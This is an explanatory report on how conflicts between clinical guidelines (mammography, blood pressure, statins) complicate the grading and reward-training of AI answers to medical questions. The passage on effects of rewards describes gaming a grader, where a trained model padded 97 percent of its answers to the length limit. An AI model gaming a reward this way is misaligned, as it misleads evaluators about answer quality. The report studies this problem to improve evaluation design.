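# Conflicting clinical guidelines as a test of rewarding AI answers that disclose expert disagreement

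## Clinical guidelines and the grading of AI answers

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for care published by a professional society, a government body or an expert panel. Doctors use guidelines to decide who should have a test, when to start a drug and how far to take a treatment. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*, the Institute of Medicine (2011) set a stricter standard, under which the recommendations should draw on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A systematic review finds and appraises the relevant studies by methods fixed in advance. Many guidelines fall short of this standard. The Institute cites one set of practice bulletins from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists in which only 29 percent of the recommendations had good and consistent scientific evidence behind them.

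Specialty societies, disease advocacy groups, health plans, commercial companies and publicly funded panels have produced thousands of clinical guidelines. The Institute of Medicine found that their recommendations often conflict and that doctors have little to help them tell which to trust. In 1990, an earlier committee of the Institute had proposed that guidelines are reliable if a second group of experts, given the same evidence and methods, would produce essentially the same statements. In practice, panels use different methods, and two competent panels can read the same trials and give different advice. A guideline conflict exists when two current guidelines recommend incompatible actions for the same patient at the same decision point.

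### How the USPSTF grades a recommendation

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel of sixteen experts that advises on screening, counselling and preventive medication for people without symptoms. It gives each recommendation a letter based on how large the service's net benefit is (its benefits less its harms) and how certain the panel is of that. The definitions below come from the USPSTF procedure manual. The counts come from *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026), which covers all 142 recommendations on the panel's website in May 2025.

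| Grade | What the panel has concluded | What it suggests to doctors | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High certainty that the net benefit is substantial | Offer or provide the service | 14 |
| B | High certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one | Offer or provide the service | 40 |
| C | At least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small | Offer it to selected patients, depending on their circumstances | 8 |
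| D | Moderate or high certainty of no net benefit, or of harms that outweigh the benefits | Discourage the service | 22 |
| I | Too little evidence to weigh benefits against harms | If offering it, make sure patients understand the uncertainty | 58 |

The I, which is easy to misread, means that the evidence is insufficient. The panel does not count it as a recommendation for or against. It was the most common outcome, at about 41 percent of the list. A chatbot that turned an I into "not recommended" would misreport the USPSTF.

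A grade applies to a service for a particular group of people, so one test can have several grades. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* gives the example of colorectal cancer screening, which has a B for ages 45 to 49, an A for ages 50 to 75, and a C after that.

A USPSTF grade passes when two thirds of the current members vote for it. The panel publishes no minority reports and leaves vote counts out of its minutes, so the public sees little of its internal dissent. Patients usually learn that experts disagree only when another body publishes different advice. The panel does not consider a service's financial cost when grading it, but most US insurers must cover services graded A or B at no charge to the patient, as AcademyHealth explains in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026).

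### How a judgement of an answer becomes a training signal

AI developers also rely on people's judgements, in their case about text. People called raters judge AI answers, and developers use these judgements to test or train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers ask for a choice instead of a mark because people's marks are inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. Its output is the reward, the score that the first model is trained to raise. This training makes preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less so, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

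*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, however, that comparisons reveal only differences in reward between answers. If half the raters prefer one answer and half prefer the other, the best fit under the usual statistical model gives both answers the same reward, so training favours neither. The result would be the same whether every rater was indifferent or half were certain that one answer was better and half were certain that the other was.

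The other common method grades an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists HealthBench among the evaluations the company uses to measure progress on health questions. Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers often use a grader model, a language model that judges answers in place of a human rater. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set-up in which some criteria name things a good answer should contain and others name faults. The grader model gives a yes or no on each criterion, and a formula combines the weighted verdicts into one reward.

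Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied this to medicine. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items based on a reference answer. The model in training then produced 16 answers to each prompt, a grader model scored them against the rubric, and training reinforced the higher-scoring answers. On HealthBench, the best version improved by up to 31 percent, in relative terms, over a baseline whose grader gave an overall mark without a rubric. This gain depends on the reference answers. If a reference answer follows one medical body, its rubric will probably reward that body's advice, and the grader model will then mark down an answer that follows another.

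The choice of grader model also matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, kept the rubrics fixed and trained five copies of the same small model, each with a different grader. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The choice of grader therefore changed the score by up to 0.043, while training added between 0.039 and 0.082.

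Liu and colleagues then tried two graders together. Averaging their scores gave a result of 0.307, lower than the better grader had achieved alone. Excluding from the training update the answers on which the two graders disagreed most, about 5 percent of the total, raised the score to 0.347. This makes sense if graders disagree because one of them has made a mistake. But if they disagree because each favours a different medical body, the same step would remove answers about contested care, and the model would learn nothing from them.

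### One question and two raters

A 43-year-old woman at average risk and with no symptoms asks a chatbot whether she should have a mammogram. The chatbot tells her to have one now and then every two years.

One rater follows the USPSTF, whose *Breast Cancer* (2024) recommends that schedule from the age of 40, and gives the answer full marks. Another follows the American College of Physicians, whose *New guidance from ACP* (2026) advises women in their forties to discuss their risk, and the benefits and harms of screening, with a doctor. This rater marks the answer down for leaving out the discussion in which the woman was supposed to decide. Both raters have correctly compared the answer with a current guideline from a qualified body. If their marks are used in training, what the model learns about mammograms depends on which rater the developer happened to hire.

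Adding raters does not remove the problem when they all work from the same text. Johnson and Gaissmaier used a language model to check chatbots' answers against USPSTF advice, ran the check twice, and found that the two runs agreed closely. This was the right comparison for measuring consistency with the USPSTF, which was their purpose. Used as a reward, it would be single-reference scoring, which marks an answer right only if it matches one chosen source. An answer in line with the American College of Physicians could then be marked wrong every time.

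The chatbot could have answered the woman in other ways. What separates them is how they treat the disagreement.

A reporting answer tells her that the bodies differ and what each advises, without choosing between them. For example, it might read, "The USPSTF recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40, while the American College of Physicians advises women in their forties to discuss the benefits and harms with a doctor before deciding."

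A resolving answer also tells her that the bodies differ, and then argues for one course in her case. For example, an AI might answer, "The USPSTF recommends screening from 40, and the American College of Physicians recommends a discussion first. But you told me you would accept a false alarm to lower the chance of a late diagnosis, so I would book the mammogram."

An ignoring answer gives one body's advice as if nobody disputed it. For example: "At 43 you should have a mammogram every two years."

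Reporting and resolving answers both include disclosure, which means telling the reader that the disagreement exists and who holds which position. A resolving answer and an ignoring answer may well send the woman to the same appointment, but only the resolving one tells her that another respected body would have started differently. An ignoring answer need not favour screening. It could take the other side by telling her to talk it over with her doctor and leaving out that the USPSTF recommends screening at her age. This report calls a sentence such as "guidelines vary, ask your doctor" an empty hedge, because it names no body and no position and so discloses almost nothing.

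### Why guideline conflicts make good test cases

Most expert disagreements would make poor tests because it is often unclear who holds which view, how firmly, or whether they still do. Medical bodies, however, publish dated positions under their own names. For example, the USPSTF issued its mammography recommendation on 30 April 2024, and the American College of Physicians issued its guidance on 17 April 2026.

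A rater can check a claim about a disagreement between guidelines without knowing which guideline is right. For example, the sentence "the USPSTF recommends routine mammograms from the age of 50" was correct under the panel's 2016 recommendation, which left screening in the forties to individual decision, but it has been wrong since April 2024. A rater can confirm this in a few minutes by reading the USPSTF statement, but nobody can look up the right answer to when a woman of 43 should start screening. The panel found no randomised trial designed to compare starting ages that reported deaths, illness or quality of life.

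The bodies also publicly dispute one another's guidance. After the American College of Physicians published its guidance, the American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging issued a joint statement against it, which The ASCO Post reprinted in *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines*. The two societies, which want yearly screening from 40, wrote that the USPSTF agrees that this schedule saves the most lives. The USPSTF nevertheless recommends mammograms every two years, because it judges that this gives a better balance of benefits and harms. A hurried reader or a language model could easily conclude from the joint statement that the USPSTF recommends yearly mammograms, and an answer that said so would misreport its position, regardless of which schedule is better.

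Records change, so each test question also needs a date. An answer key from 2024, for example, would have missed the new guidance from the American College of Physicians. In September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named eight new members to the USPSTF, as KSL reported in *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*. On 19 and 20 November the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025. None of the three draft recommendations that AcademyHealth lists from that meeting concerns breast cancer, but the panel, half of whose members are new, may come to see old topics differently.

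### Treatment, answer and reward

Grading the model on whether it correctly tells the woman to have the mammogram or not conflates three questions that need different evidence.

The right treatment depends on what happens to patients and on how much they mind the various outcomes. A guideline is a panel's best judgement of which treatment is right, and it can be mistaken. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, argue that developers too often take expert opinion and guidelines as ground truth, and that they should train and test medical models on records of what happened to treated patients. Better data of that kind might well reduce some conflicts between guidelines, but a woman would still have to decide how to weigh a false alarm against a missed cancer.

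Whether an answer is good depends on whether its claims are accurate, whether it leaves out anything important, and whether the reader can act on it. A chatbot can give a good answer even when the best treatment is unknown, because it can describe an open dispute accurately. An answer that recommends what later turns out to be the best treatment can still be poor if it gave the reader a false picture of how sure anyone was.

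A reward shapes how a model answers thousands of other questions, so its effect on the model's habits matters as much as the answer being graded. Liu and colleagues give an example unrelated to guidelines. After a model was trained with one of their graders, 97 percent of its answers ran to the limit of 4,000 characters, up from about 4 percent, and it scored lower than the untrained model on a test that cut off long answers. Similarly, a model rewarded for disclosing disagreement about mammograms might start to report disagreements on questions where the medical bodies all give the same advice.

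## Mammography: why bodies recommend different starting ages

A rater checking an answer about when to start mammograms needs to know what each body currently recommends. To judge whether it explains the conflict fairly, the rater also needs to know why the bodies disagree.

### Current positions

The recommendations below are for women at average risk. The American College of Physicians (ACP) excludes women who have had breast cancer or a high-risk breast lesion, who carry a mutation in a gene such as BRCA1 or BRCA2, or who had high-dose radiation to the chest when young. The USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) excludes almost the same groups, but it does apply to most women whose mother or sister had breast cancer.

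Two of the other American positions come from the American Cancer Society, a charity, and from radiology societies. The charity set out its advice in *Breast Cancer Screening for Women at Average Risk* (2015), and its 2017 chart shows that advice by age band. The American College of Radiology restated the radiologists' position in April 2026 in *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines May Cost Lives*. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Breast Cancer (Update)* (2024) and the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* are written largely for public programmes, which invite women in a set age band. Britain's National Health Service runs such a programme.

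| Body | Date | Starting age | Interval | Stopping age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF | April 2024 | 40 | Every 2 years | 74; too little evidence to advise after that |
| American College of Physicians | April 2026 | 50; individual decision at 40 to 49 | Every 2 years | Discuss stopping from 75 |
| American Cancer Society | 2015 | 45; choice from 40 | Yearly to 54, then every 2 years or yearly | When life expectancy falls below 10 years |
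| American College of Radiology and Society of Breast Imaging | 2021, restated April 2026 | 40 | Yearly | No age limit, unless severe illness limits life expectancy |
| Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care | 2024, draft only | 50; on request from 40 | Every 2 to 3 years | 74 |
| National Health Service, Britain | Long-standing programme | 50, with the first invitation by 53 | Every 3 years | 71st birthday; on request after that |
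| European Commission | As published in July 2026 | 45 | Every 2 or 3 years at 45 to 49, 2 at 50 to 69, 3 at 70 to 74 | 74 |

According to the abstract of the ACP's guidance, *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026), doctors should start mammograms every two years for women in their forties who want screening after discussing it. This is the same schedule the USPSTF recommends. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, summarises the guidance less permissively, as a recommendation to start at 50. The two bodies differ over women in their forties who have no firm view. The USPSTF would screen them, while under the ACP's guidance they may reasonably wait, according to Baranwal (2026) in *ACP Recommends Biennial Mammography for Women Aged 50–74 Years*.

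Canada's position is less clear. The task force has marked its 2018 guideline as no longer current, and the 2024 replacement was still a draft when the government disbanded the panel. *Canada launches new preventive health advisory committee after disbanding task force* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that the health minister paused the panel's work in March 2025, after complaints that it would not change its breast screening advice, and that the government launched a new committee in its place in June 2026. Meanwhile, some provinces had begun offering mammograms from age 40 or 45. Manitoba will offer them from 40 starting on 31 December 2026, according to *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40* (Gerrard, 2026). A chatbot that tells a woman in Manitoba what "Canada recommends" could therefore be citing a disbanded panel's draft rather than her own province's policy.

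Nearly all European countries have national screening programmes, but these differ in which ages they invite and how often, according to DenseBreast-info, an education site on breast density.

### The evidence the panels share

These bodies have mostly read the same research. AuntMinnie's *New ACP breast screening guidelines address supplemental imaging* reports that the ACP drew on other organisations' guidelines, including those of the USPSTF and the European Commission and the Canadian draft. The ACP therefore had the USPSTF's evidence and still gave different advice.

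The evidence comes from randomised trials, observational studies and computer models. The trials compared women who were offered screening with women who were not, but the earliest began recruiting more than 30 years ago. A review for the USPSTF pooled the trials and found 8 percent fewer breast cancer deaths among women screened at 39 to 49, with a margin of error from 25 percent fewer to 2 percent more. For women in their sixties, the reduction was 33 percent. Observational studies, which follow women who did or did not attend screening, are more recent and usually show larger effects. Computer models combine data from many sources to estimate the effects of schedules that no trial has compared.

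Much of the factual dispute arises because trials and observational studies differ on how much screening reduces deaths. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care estimates that about 1.8 of every 1,000 unscreened women in their forties would die of breast cancer over ten years. The trials suggest that screening cuts this risk by 15 percent, which would prevent 0.27 deaths per 1,000 women. The cohort studies suggest a cut of 52 percent, which would prevent 0.94.

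Both estimates have known weaknesses. Women who attend screening tend to be healthier and better off than those who don't, so observational studies can overstate the benefit of mammograms. Trials avoid this by counting every woman invited, but some never attended, so trials understate the benefit for those who do. The trials also used older equipment, and newer machines would make screening more useful than the trials suggest. But the trials predate treatments that now save some women whose cancers are found late, which would make screening less useful.

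The next table compares the USPSTF's numbers with those in the Canadian draft, which are the more detailed among the ACP's sources for women in their forties. A false positive is a result that leads to further tests when there is no cancer. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble in the woman's lifetime.

| Per 1,000 women | USPSTF: starting at 40 instead of 50, over a lifetime | Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care: screening in the forties, over ten years |
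|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths averted | 1.3 (models) | 0.27 (trials) to 0.94 (cohort studies) |
| False positives | About 500 more | 368 |
| Biopsies that find no cancer | 66 to 67 over ten years of two-yearly screening, not specific to the forties | 55 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 2 more (range 0 to 4) | About 2 (range 0.9 to 3.0) |

The columns cover different periods, so they cannot match exactly, but the two panels give broadly similar figures for the harms. They differ much more on deaths averted, partly because a cancer caught at 48 might otherwise have killed at 60, which is outside the ten-year window.

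The window does not explain the whole difference, because the Canadian task force also commissioned a lifetime model of the same two schedules. That model estimated that starting at 40 would avert 0.52 more deaths per 1,000, compared with 1.3 in the American models. The estimates for screening every two years from 50 to 74 are close, at 6.45 deaths averted in the Canadian model and 6.7 in the American ones, so the main difference is in the benefit of screening during the forties. The Canadian figure was provisional because the modellers were already moving to a newer version of their software.

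### How a panel turns a gradual change into an age

The benefits and harms of screening change gradually with age, with no abrupt shift at 40, 45 or 50. According to the trial estimates in the Canadian draft, ten years of screening averts 0.27 deaths per 1,000 women in their forties, 0.50 in their fifties, 0.65 in their sixties and 0.92 at 70 to 74. Extra tests in women without cancer become less common across these ages. Each panel sets its starting age where it judges the benefit to be large enough.

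The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care worked with patients and clinical experts to set the smallest effects it would count as important over ten years, and it published these thresholds. For breast cancer deaths it used one fewer per 1,000, and also tried a laxer threshold of 0.5. For harms it used 5 overdiagnosed cancers, 150 women with extra tests and 15 with biopsies.

For women in their forties, the extra tests and biopsies are far above their thresholds, and overdiagnosis is below its own. The trial estimate for deaths averted is below both of its thresholds, so the task force described the effect as "little to no difference". The observational estimates meet the lower threshold. For women in their fifties, the trial estimate of 0.50 equals the lower threshold. If the panel had chosen a threshold of 0.25, the same trials would have shown an important benefit for women in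 their forties as well.

The task force also reviewed studies of women's preferences and concluded that most women in their forties may not think the benefits of screening outweigh the harms. But it found that preferences varied, and it rated its certainty in the overall recommendation as very low. Its draft therefore suggests not screening women in their forties routinely, but giving a screening appointment to any informed woman who asks for one.

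The USPSTF judged the harms of screening every two years from age 40 to 74 to be small and the net benefit moderate, without using numerical thresholds. In its models, starting at 40 leads to roughly 390 extra false positives and one or two overdiagnosed cancers for each extra death averted, and the panel accepted that tradeoff.

In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force left the decision to individual women in their forties, though it already thought the benefits of screening at that age outweighed the harms, by a smaller margin than it later found. No new trial prompted it to lower the starting age to 40. It cited a rise in breast cancer among women in their forties, averaging 2 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, and new models that showed a larger benefit. It also considered the benefit to Black women, who are about 40 percent more likely than white women to die of breast cancer. The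 models estimated that starting at 40 would avert an additional 1.8 deaths per 1,000 Black women.

The ACP, unlike the USPSTF, also considers cost, as its guidelines chair, Carolyn Crandall, told Healio.

### The ACP's reasons

The ACP bases its case on uncertainty about screening women in their forties. Its chief scientific officer, Amir Qaseem, told Swift, in *ACP Updates Guidance on Breast Cancer Screening for Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Women*, that women should hear about a small absolute reduction in deaths and no difference in advanced cancers. Screening is supposed to save lives by finding cancers before they spread, so a screened group should end up with fewer advanced cancers. If it does not, there is reason to doubt how many lives screening saves. However, the Canadian draft found only one trial that reported stage at diagnosis for women in their forties, and rated its evidence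 as very low certainty.

The harms are better established and affect many more women. The ACP states that 50 to 60 percent of women who have yearly mammograms for ten years will get at least one false positive, and that this discourages some of them from later screening. The ACP concludes that when the benefit is small and uncertain and the harm is common, the woman should decide. Mara Schonberg, a Harvard internist who was not speaking for the ACP, defended this position to Swift as respect for women's judgement and called some societies' insistence on yearly screening from 40 "paternalistic".

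The 50 to 60 percent figure applies to yearly screening, which the ACP does not recommend to anyone at average risk. The USPSTF reports a 10-year probability of a false positive of 50 to 56 percent for yearly screening and 36 to 38 percent for screening every two years, depending on the type of mammogram. These estimates come from *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, which covered almost three million examinations. An answer that used the yearly figure to discourage a woman from screening every two years would overstate her risk of a false positive by around half.

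The ACP also had rules about which guidelines to consider. Healio's *ACP issues new guidance on breast cancer screening in women* (2026) quotes Crandall on why the ACP left out two of the bodies that disagree with it. The American Cancer Society's guideline was more than five years old, and the radiologists' recommendations were not based on a systematic review. Both rules are defensible, and the second follows the Institute of Medicine's standard, but they excluded the two American positions most in favour of yearly screening.

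### The radiologists' reply

The American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging answered that screening is meant to prevent death, and that its harms are not fatal. Most women called back after a mammogram need only more images or an ultrasound. The two groups write that the anxiety is brief and that nearly all women who have had a false positive still support regular screening. If that is right, comparing hundreds of false alarms with one prevented death gives the false alarms far too much weight.

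They add that waiting until 50 would hurt some women more than others. Among Asian, Black and Hispanic women, a third of breast cancers appear before that age. Late diagnosis can also harm women who survive, because treating an advanced cancer can require more extensive surgery and chemotherapy. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that cancers in younger women can be more aggressive, which is an argument for annual screening.

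Some evidence supports yearly screening at this age. One American study compared cancers found with screening every year and every two years, and saw no difference in any age group. However, premenopausal women screened every two years were 28 percent more likely to have a cancer diagnosed at stage IIB or later. The USPSTF discounts this result because the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for chance. The USPSTF found no trial comparing yearly screening with screening every two years. A Finnish trial of women in their forties compared invitations every year with invitations every three years and reported similar mortality in both groups.

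The statement's most striking estimate is less well supported than the rest of its argument. The two societies write that screening only women aged 50 to 74, every other year, "as called for by ACP", may cause up to 10,000 additional deaths a year in the United States. About 43,000 American women died of breast cancer in 2023, so this would be an increase of nearly a quarter. The societies cite a 2011 article for the estimate, which assumes no screening for women in their forties, a policy the ACP did not recommend. They also point out that the breast cancer death rate has fallen by 40 percent since screening became widespread in the 1980s, but treatment also improved over those years.

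They also say that the ACP is out of step with nearly every other national society. That is fair for the United States, where the other three positions in the table all start routine screening by 45. But the ACP's position looks ordinary next to the British programme or the Canadian draft.

### What newer trials settle

In 2024 the USPSTF named the WISDOM trial as a possible source of better evidence. The results appeared in *JAMA* in December 2025. The trial assigned about 28,000 American women aged 40 to 74 either to yearly mammograms or to a schedule based on each woman's risk, estimated partly from genetic tests. In the risk-based group, women at the highest risk had a mammogram or an MRI every six months, while low-risk women in their forties waited to start screening until they turned 50 or their risk rose.

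The risk-based group did not have more cancers at stage IIB or later than the yearly group, within the margin the investigators had set in advance. It did not have fewer biopsies either, although they had hoped it would.

This is evidence against the view that every woman needs a mammogram each year from 40. It is much weaker evidence on the dispute between the USPSTF and the ACP, since no group in the trial followed either body's schedule. The trial also used stage at diagnosis as a stand-in for deaths, which take longer to appear. And because it tested a whole package, its result combines outcomes for low-risk women who waited with those for high-risk women who had extra scans.

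The modelling study *Five-Year Absolute Risk–Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening in the US* similarly found nine risk-based schedules that averted at least as many deaths as screening every two years from 40 to 74, with 8 to 23 percent fewer false positives. One of them offers no screening to women whose five-year risk of breast cancer is 0.8 percent or less, screens most others every two years, and screens yearly at 1.8 percent or above. It averted 7.2 deaths per 1,000 women, compared with 6.8 under the age-based schedule. If schedules like these replaced age limits, panels would debate risk thresholds instead of starting ages. They would have better information about each woman, but would still have to decide how much benefit justifies a false positive.

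### Facts and values

If two bodies would still give different advice after accepting the same numbers, at least part of their disagreement is about values.

The USPSTF and the radiologists would probably still disagree even if they agreed on the facts. Both accept that yearly screening from 40 averts the most deaths in the models. The USPSTF rejects it because it would lead to more false positives and more overdiagnosis than screening every two years, with each rising by about 50 percent, while the radiologists think the benefit justifies those harms. The radiologists also dispute some of the facts. They put overdiagnosis at 10 percent of breast cancers or less, while the trials that the USPSTF relies on give 11 to 19 percent.

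More of the dispute between the USPSTF and the ACP is factual. Both prefer a two-year interval and take false positives seriously, but they disagree about how much screening benefits women in their forties and how far to trust models that estimate that benefit. A trial that firmly established 1.3 deaths averted per 1,000 might well persuade the ACP to agree with the USPSTF, while one that established 0.27 would put pressure on the USPSTF to return to its 2016 position.

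Even then they would have to settle what a doctor should do when the balance is close. Robert Smith of the American Cancer Society told Healio that shared decision-making suits choices where the benefit is in real doubt, as with prostate cancer screening, and that by asking for it here the ACP had "cast doubt on the value of breast cancer screening". He thinks doctors should explain the test, recommend it and let women decline. Schonberg would start with the woman's preferences. More data on deaths would narrow this dispute but not end it, because it is partly about who should make the decision.

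An AI answering the 43-year-old woman can disclose the disagreements about both facts and values. It can tell her that estimates of the benefit range from about 0.3 deaths averted per 1,000 women over ten years, in old trials, to 1.3 over a lifetime, in models, and that the bodies trust these sources to different degrees. It can also tell her that screening every two years carries a more than one-in-three chance of a false alarm over ten years, and that the bodies disagree about how much that should count. Although she cannot settle the factual disagreement, she can say how much a false alarm would matter to her.

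## Blood-pressure targets and statin thresholds: how much of the conflict is real

The numbers in blood-pressure and cholesterol guidelines are harder to compare than those in the mammography dispute, where every panel means the same thing by age 40. Two organizations can publish different numbers but recommend the same treatment, or publish the same number and mean different things by it. A chatbot that compares only the numbers may therefore misjudge whether the guidelines conflict.

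### Three cut-offs for blood pressure

A blood pressure reading gives the pressure in the arteries when the heart beats (systolic) and between beats (diastolic), in millimetres of mercury. A guideline can set three cut-offs: the level that counts as high blood pressure (hypertension), the level at which a doctor should start drugs, and the target that treatment should reach. People often quote one of these as if it were another. For example, "European cardiologists use 140" is correct for their definition of hypertension, but their treatment target is below 130.

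*Debate on the 2025 Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation, and Management* (Lauder, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) gives all three cut-offs for the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology (AHA/ACC), the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) and the European Society of Hypertension (ESH). The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) addressed only the target in its 2022 guideline. *Hypertension in adults* summarises the advice of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for Britain's National Health Service. The readings below are clinic readings.

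| Body | Hypertension begins at | Drugs start at | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA/ACC, 2025 | 130/80 | 130/80: at once if risk is raised, otherwise after 3 to 6 months of lifestyle changes | Below 130/80, with encouragement to go below 120 systolic |
| ESC, 2024 | 140/90 | 140/90; 130/80 if risk is high, after 3 months of lifestyle changes | 120–129 systolic; looser from age 85 |
| ESH, 2023 | 140/90 | 140/90; 160 systolic from age 80; 130/80 with existing heart disease | 120–129 systolic to age 64; below 140 at 65 to 79; 140–150 from 80 |
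| AAFP, 2022 | Not covered | Not covered | Below 140/90; below 135/85 is optional |
| NICE, 2019, since updated | 140/90 | 160/100; 140/90 under age 80 if risk is 10% or more, or with diabetes or organ damage; optional for others under 60 | Below 140/90; below 150/90 from age 80 |

The specialist societies now largely agree on the blood pressure target for younger and middle-aged patients. The remaining split is less between America and Europe than between heart specialists and the bodies that write for general practice. Van den Born, Bejan-Angoulvant and colleagues (2025), in *Targets for treatment and optimal strategies for managing hypertension in 2025*, found that the American and European guidelines all advise getting below 130/80 if the patient's risk is high enough and the patient tolerates the treatment. For a 55-year-old who already takes blood pressure drugs, the AHA/ACC, ESC and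 ESH all aim below 130, while the AAFP and NICE accept anything under 140.

The specialists rely on trials that compared intensive with standard treatment. Lauder and colleagues, who support the lower targets, count five recent ones, all in people at high cardiovascular risk. Intensive treatment improved the primary outcome in four of them, and in three it also reduced deaths from any cause. But for people who already have cardiovascular disease, NICE's committee found no "robust or consistent clinical benefit" from lower targets, according to Practice Nurse. NICE's *Update information* dates this review to March 2022. Two of the five trials, ESPRIT and BPROAD, reported in 2024, after NICE's review and the AAFP guideline, so the age of the documents may explain part of the disagreement.

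The specialists still disagree about older patients and about how far to lower blood pressure. For a 70-year-old, the ESC guideline sets a systolic target below 130. The ESH's main goal is below 140, and it suggests considering 120 to 129 if the patient tolerates it. The AHA/ACC encourages doctors to bring systolic pressure below 120 in people at raised risk, but the ESH advises against treating to below 120/70.

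### When a label becomes a treatment

In 2017 the AHA/ACC lowered its definition of hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. The change raised the share of American adults classified as having hypertension from 32 to 46 percent, Lauder and colleagues report. The European societies kept 140/90.

A man of 50 with a blood pressure of 134/84, no other illness and a low risk of heart disease had hypertension in Boston, under the 2017 American guideline, but not in Berlin. Doctors in both cities would have told him to exercise, lose weight and eat less salt. Because the advice was the same, the difference in definitions did not amount to a guideline conflict.

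The 2025 guideline created a real conflict over how to treat this patient. The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* explains that people like him could previously stay at this level without drugs. The guideline now recommends drugs if three to six months of lifestyle changes do not bring him below 130/80. The ESC, the ESH and NICE would not start drugs for him. A chatbot relying on the 2017 guideline might still call the disagreement mainly a difference of terms, which was correct then but is now wrong.

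There is little evidence for treating him. Lauder and colleagues support the lower targets for high-risk patients but object to this extension because the large trials enrolled almost only people at high risk. One trial in apparently low-risk people, PREVER-Prevention, found that drugs delayed a rise to 140/90, but it was too small to test whether they prevented heart attacks or strokes. Even if the drugs cut his risk by the same proportion as a high-risk patient's, doctors would have to treat many more people like him to prevent one event, and side effects might not fall in proportion. The AHA/ACC strongly recommends starting drugs in this group but gives the group's target one of its weaker grades.

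A difference in definition can matter even when treatment is the same. Lauder and colleagues point out that a diagnosis affects how people see their health and may affect their insurance premiums. An answer can fairly tell the man that the guideline bodies classify his reading differently, provided it also tells him whether their advice to him differs.

The cut-off also depends on where blood pressure is measured. Many people's blood pressure rises when they see a doctor, so NICE recommends confirming a diagnosis with readings taken at home or by a device worn for a day. *Diagnosis and management of hypertension in adults* (Jones, McCormack and colleagues, 2020) gives NICE's clinic threshold as 140/90. NICE treats this as equivalent to its threshold of 135/85 for home readings. A reading of 137/86 therefore counts as hypertension if it is an average of home readings, but not if it was taken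 in a clinic.

For people with blood pressure between 130/80 and 140/90, the AHA/ACC and the ESC base the decision about drugs on overall risk, while NICE does not offer drugs. A commentary in Medical Brief calls NICE's rule illogical. A person with a systolic pressure of 138 and a 20 percent chance of cardiovascular disease over ten years gets no drug, while a person at 142 with a 10 percent chance does, though the first would probably gain about twice as much. The risk-based approach avoids this problem but adds confusion, because the AHA/ACC sets raised risk at 7.5 percent, the ESC sets it at 10 percent, and they use different calculators.

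### The 2026 American statin guideline

Statins are drugs that lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls. For people who have never had a heart attack or stroke, most guidelines base the decision to prescribe a statin on a calculator that estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk from factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking.

In March 2026 the two American heart organisations and nine other societies replaced their 2018 cholesterol guideline. The new *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026) also replaced the calculator used to estimate cardiovascular risk. The old calculator, the pooled cohort equations, was based on data from about 25,000 people, some of them born before 1930. The new one, PREVENT, was based on more recent data from about 3.3 million patients. It leaves out race, adds kidney function, covers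 ages 30 to 79 and can also estimate risk over 30 years. For the same person, PREVENT usually gives a ten-year risk 40 to 50 percent lower than the old equations do.

PREVENT's lower risk estimates are closer to what happens. In *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026) applied both calculators to 6,098 Americans followed for about ten years. Across the old calculator's risk groups, the number of heart attacks and strokes was 50 to 64 percent of the number predicted. For PREVENT, it was 81 to 115 percent. The two calculators ranked people from lowest to highest risk about equally well, so PREVENT mainly improves the estimate of how large each person's risk is.

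Since the scores fell, the panel lowered the cut-offs. The guideline includes a conversion between the old risk groups and the new ones:

| Risk group | Old calculator | PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5% | Under 3% | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable at ages 30 to 59 if LDL is 160–189 mg/dL or 30-year risk is 10% or more |
| Borderline | 5% to under 7.5% | 3% to under 5% | Consider a moderate-intensity statin after a discussion |
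| Intermediate | 7.5% to under 20% | 5% to under 10% | Start at least a moderate-intensity statin |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

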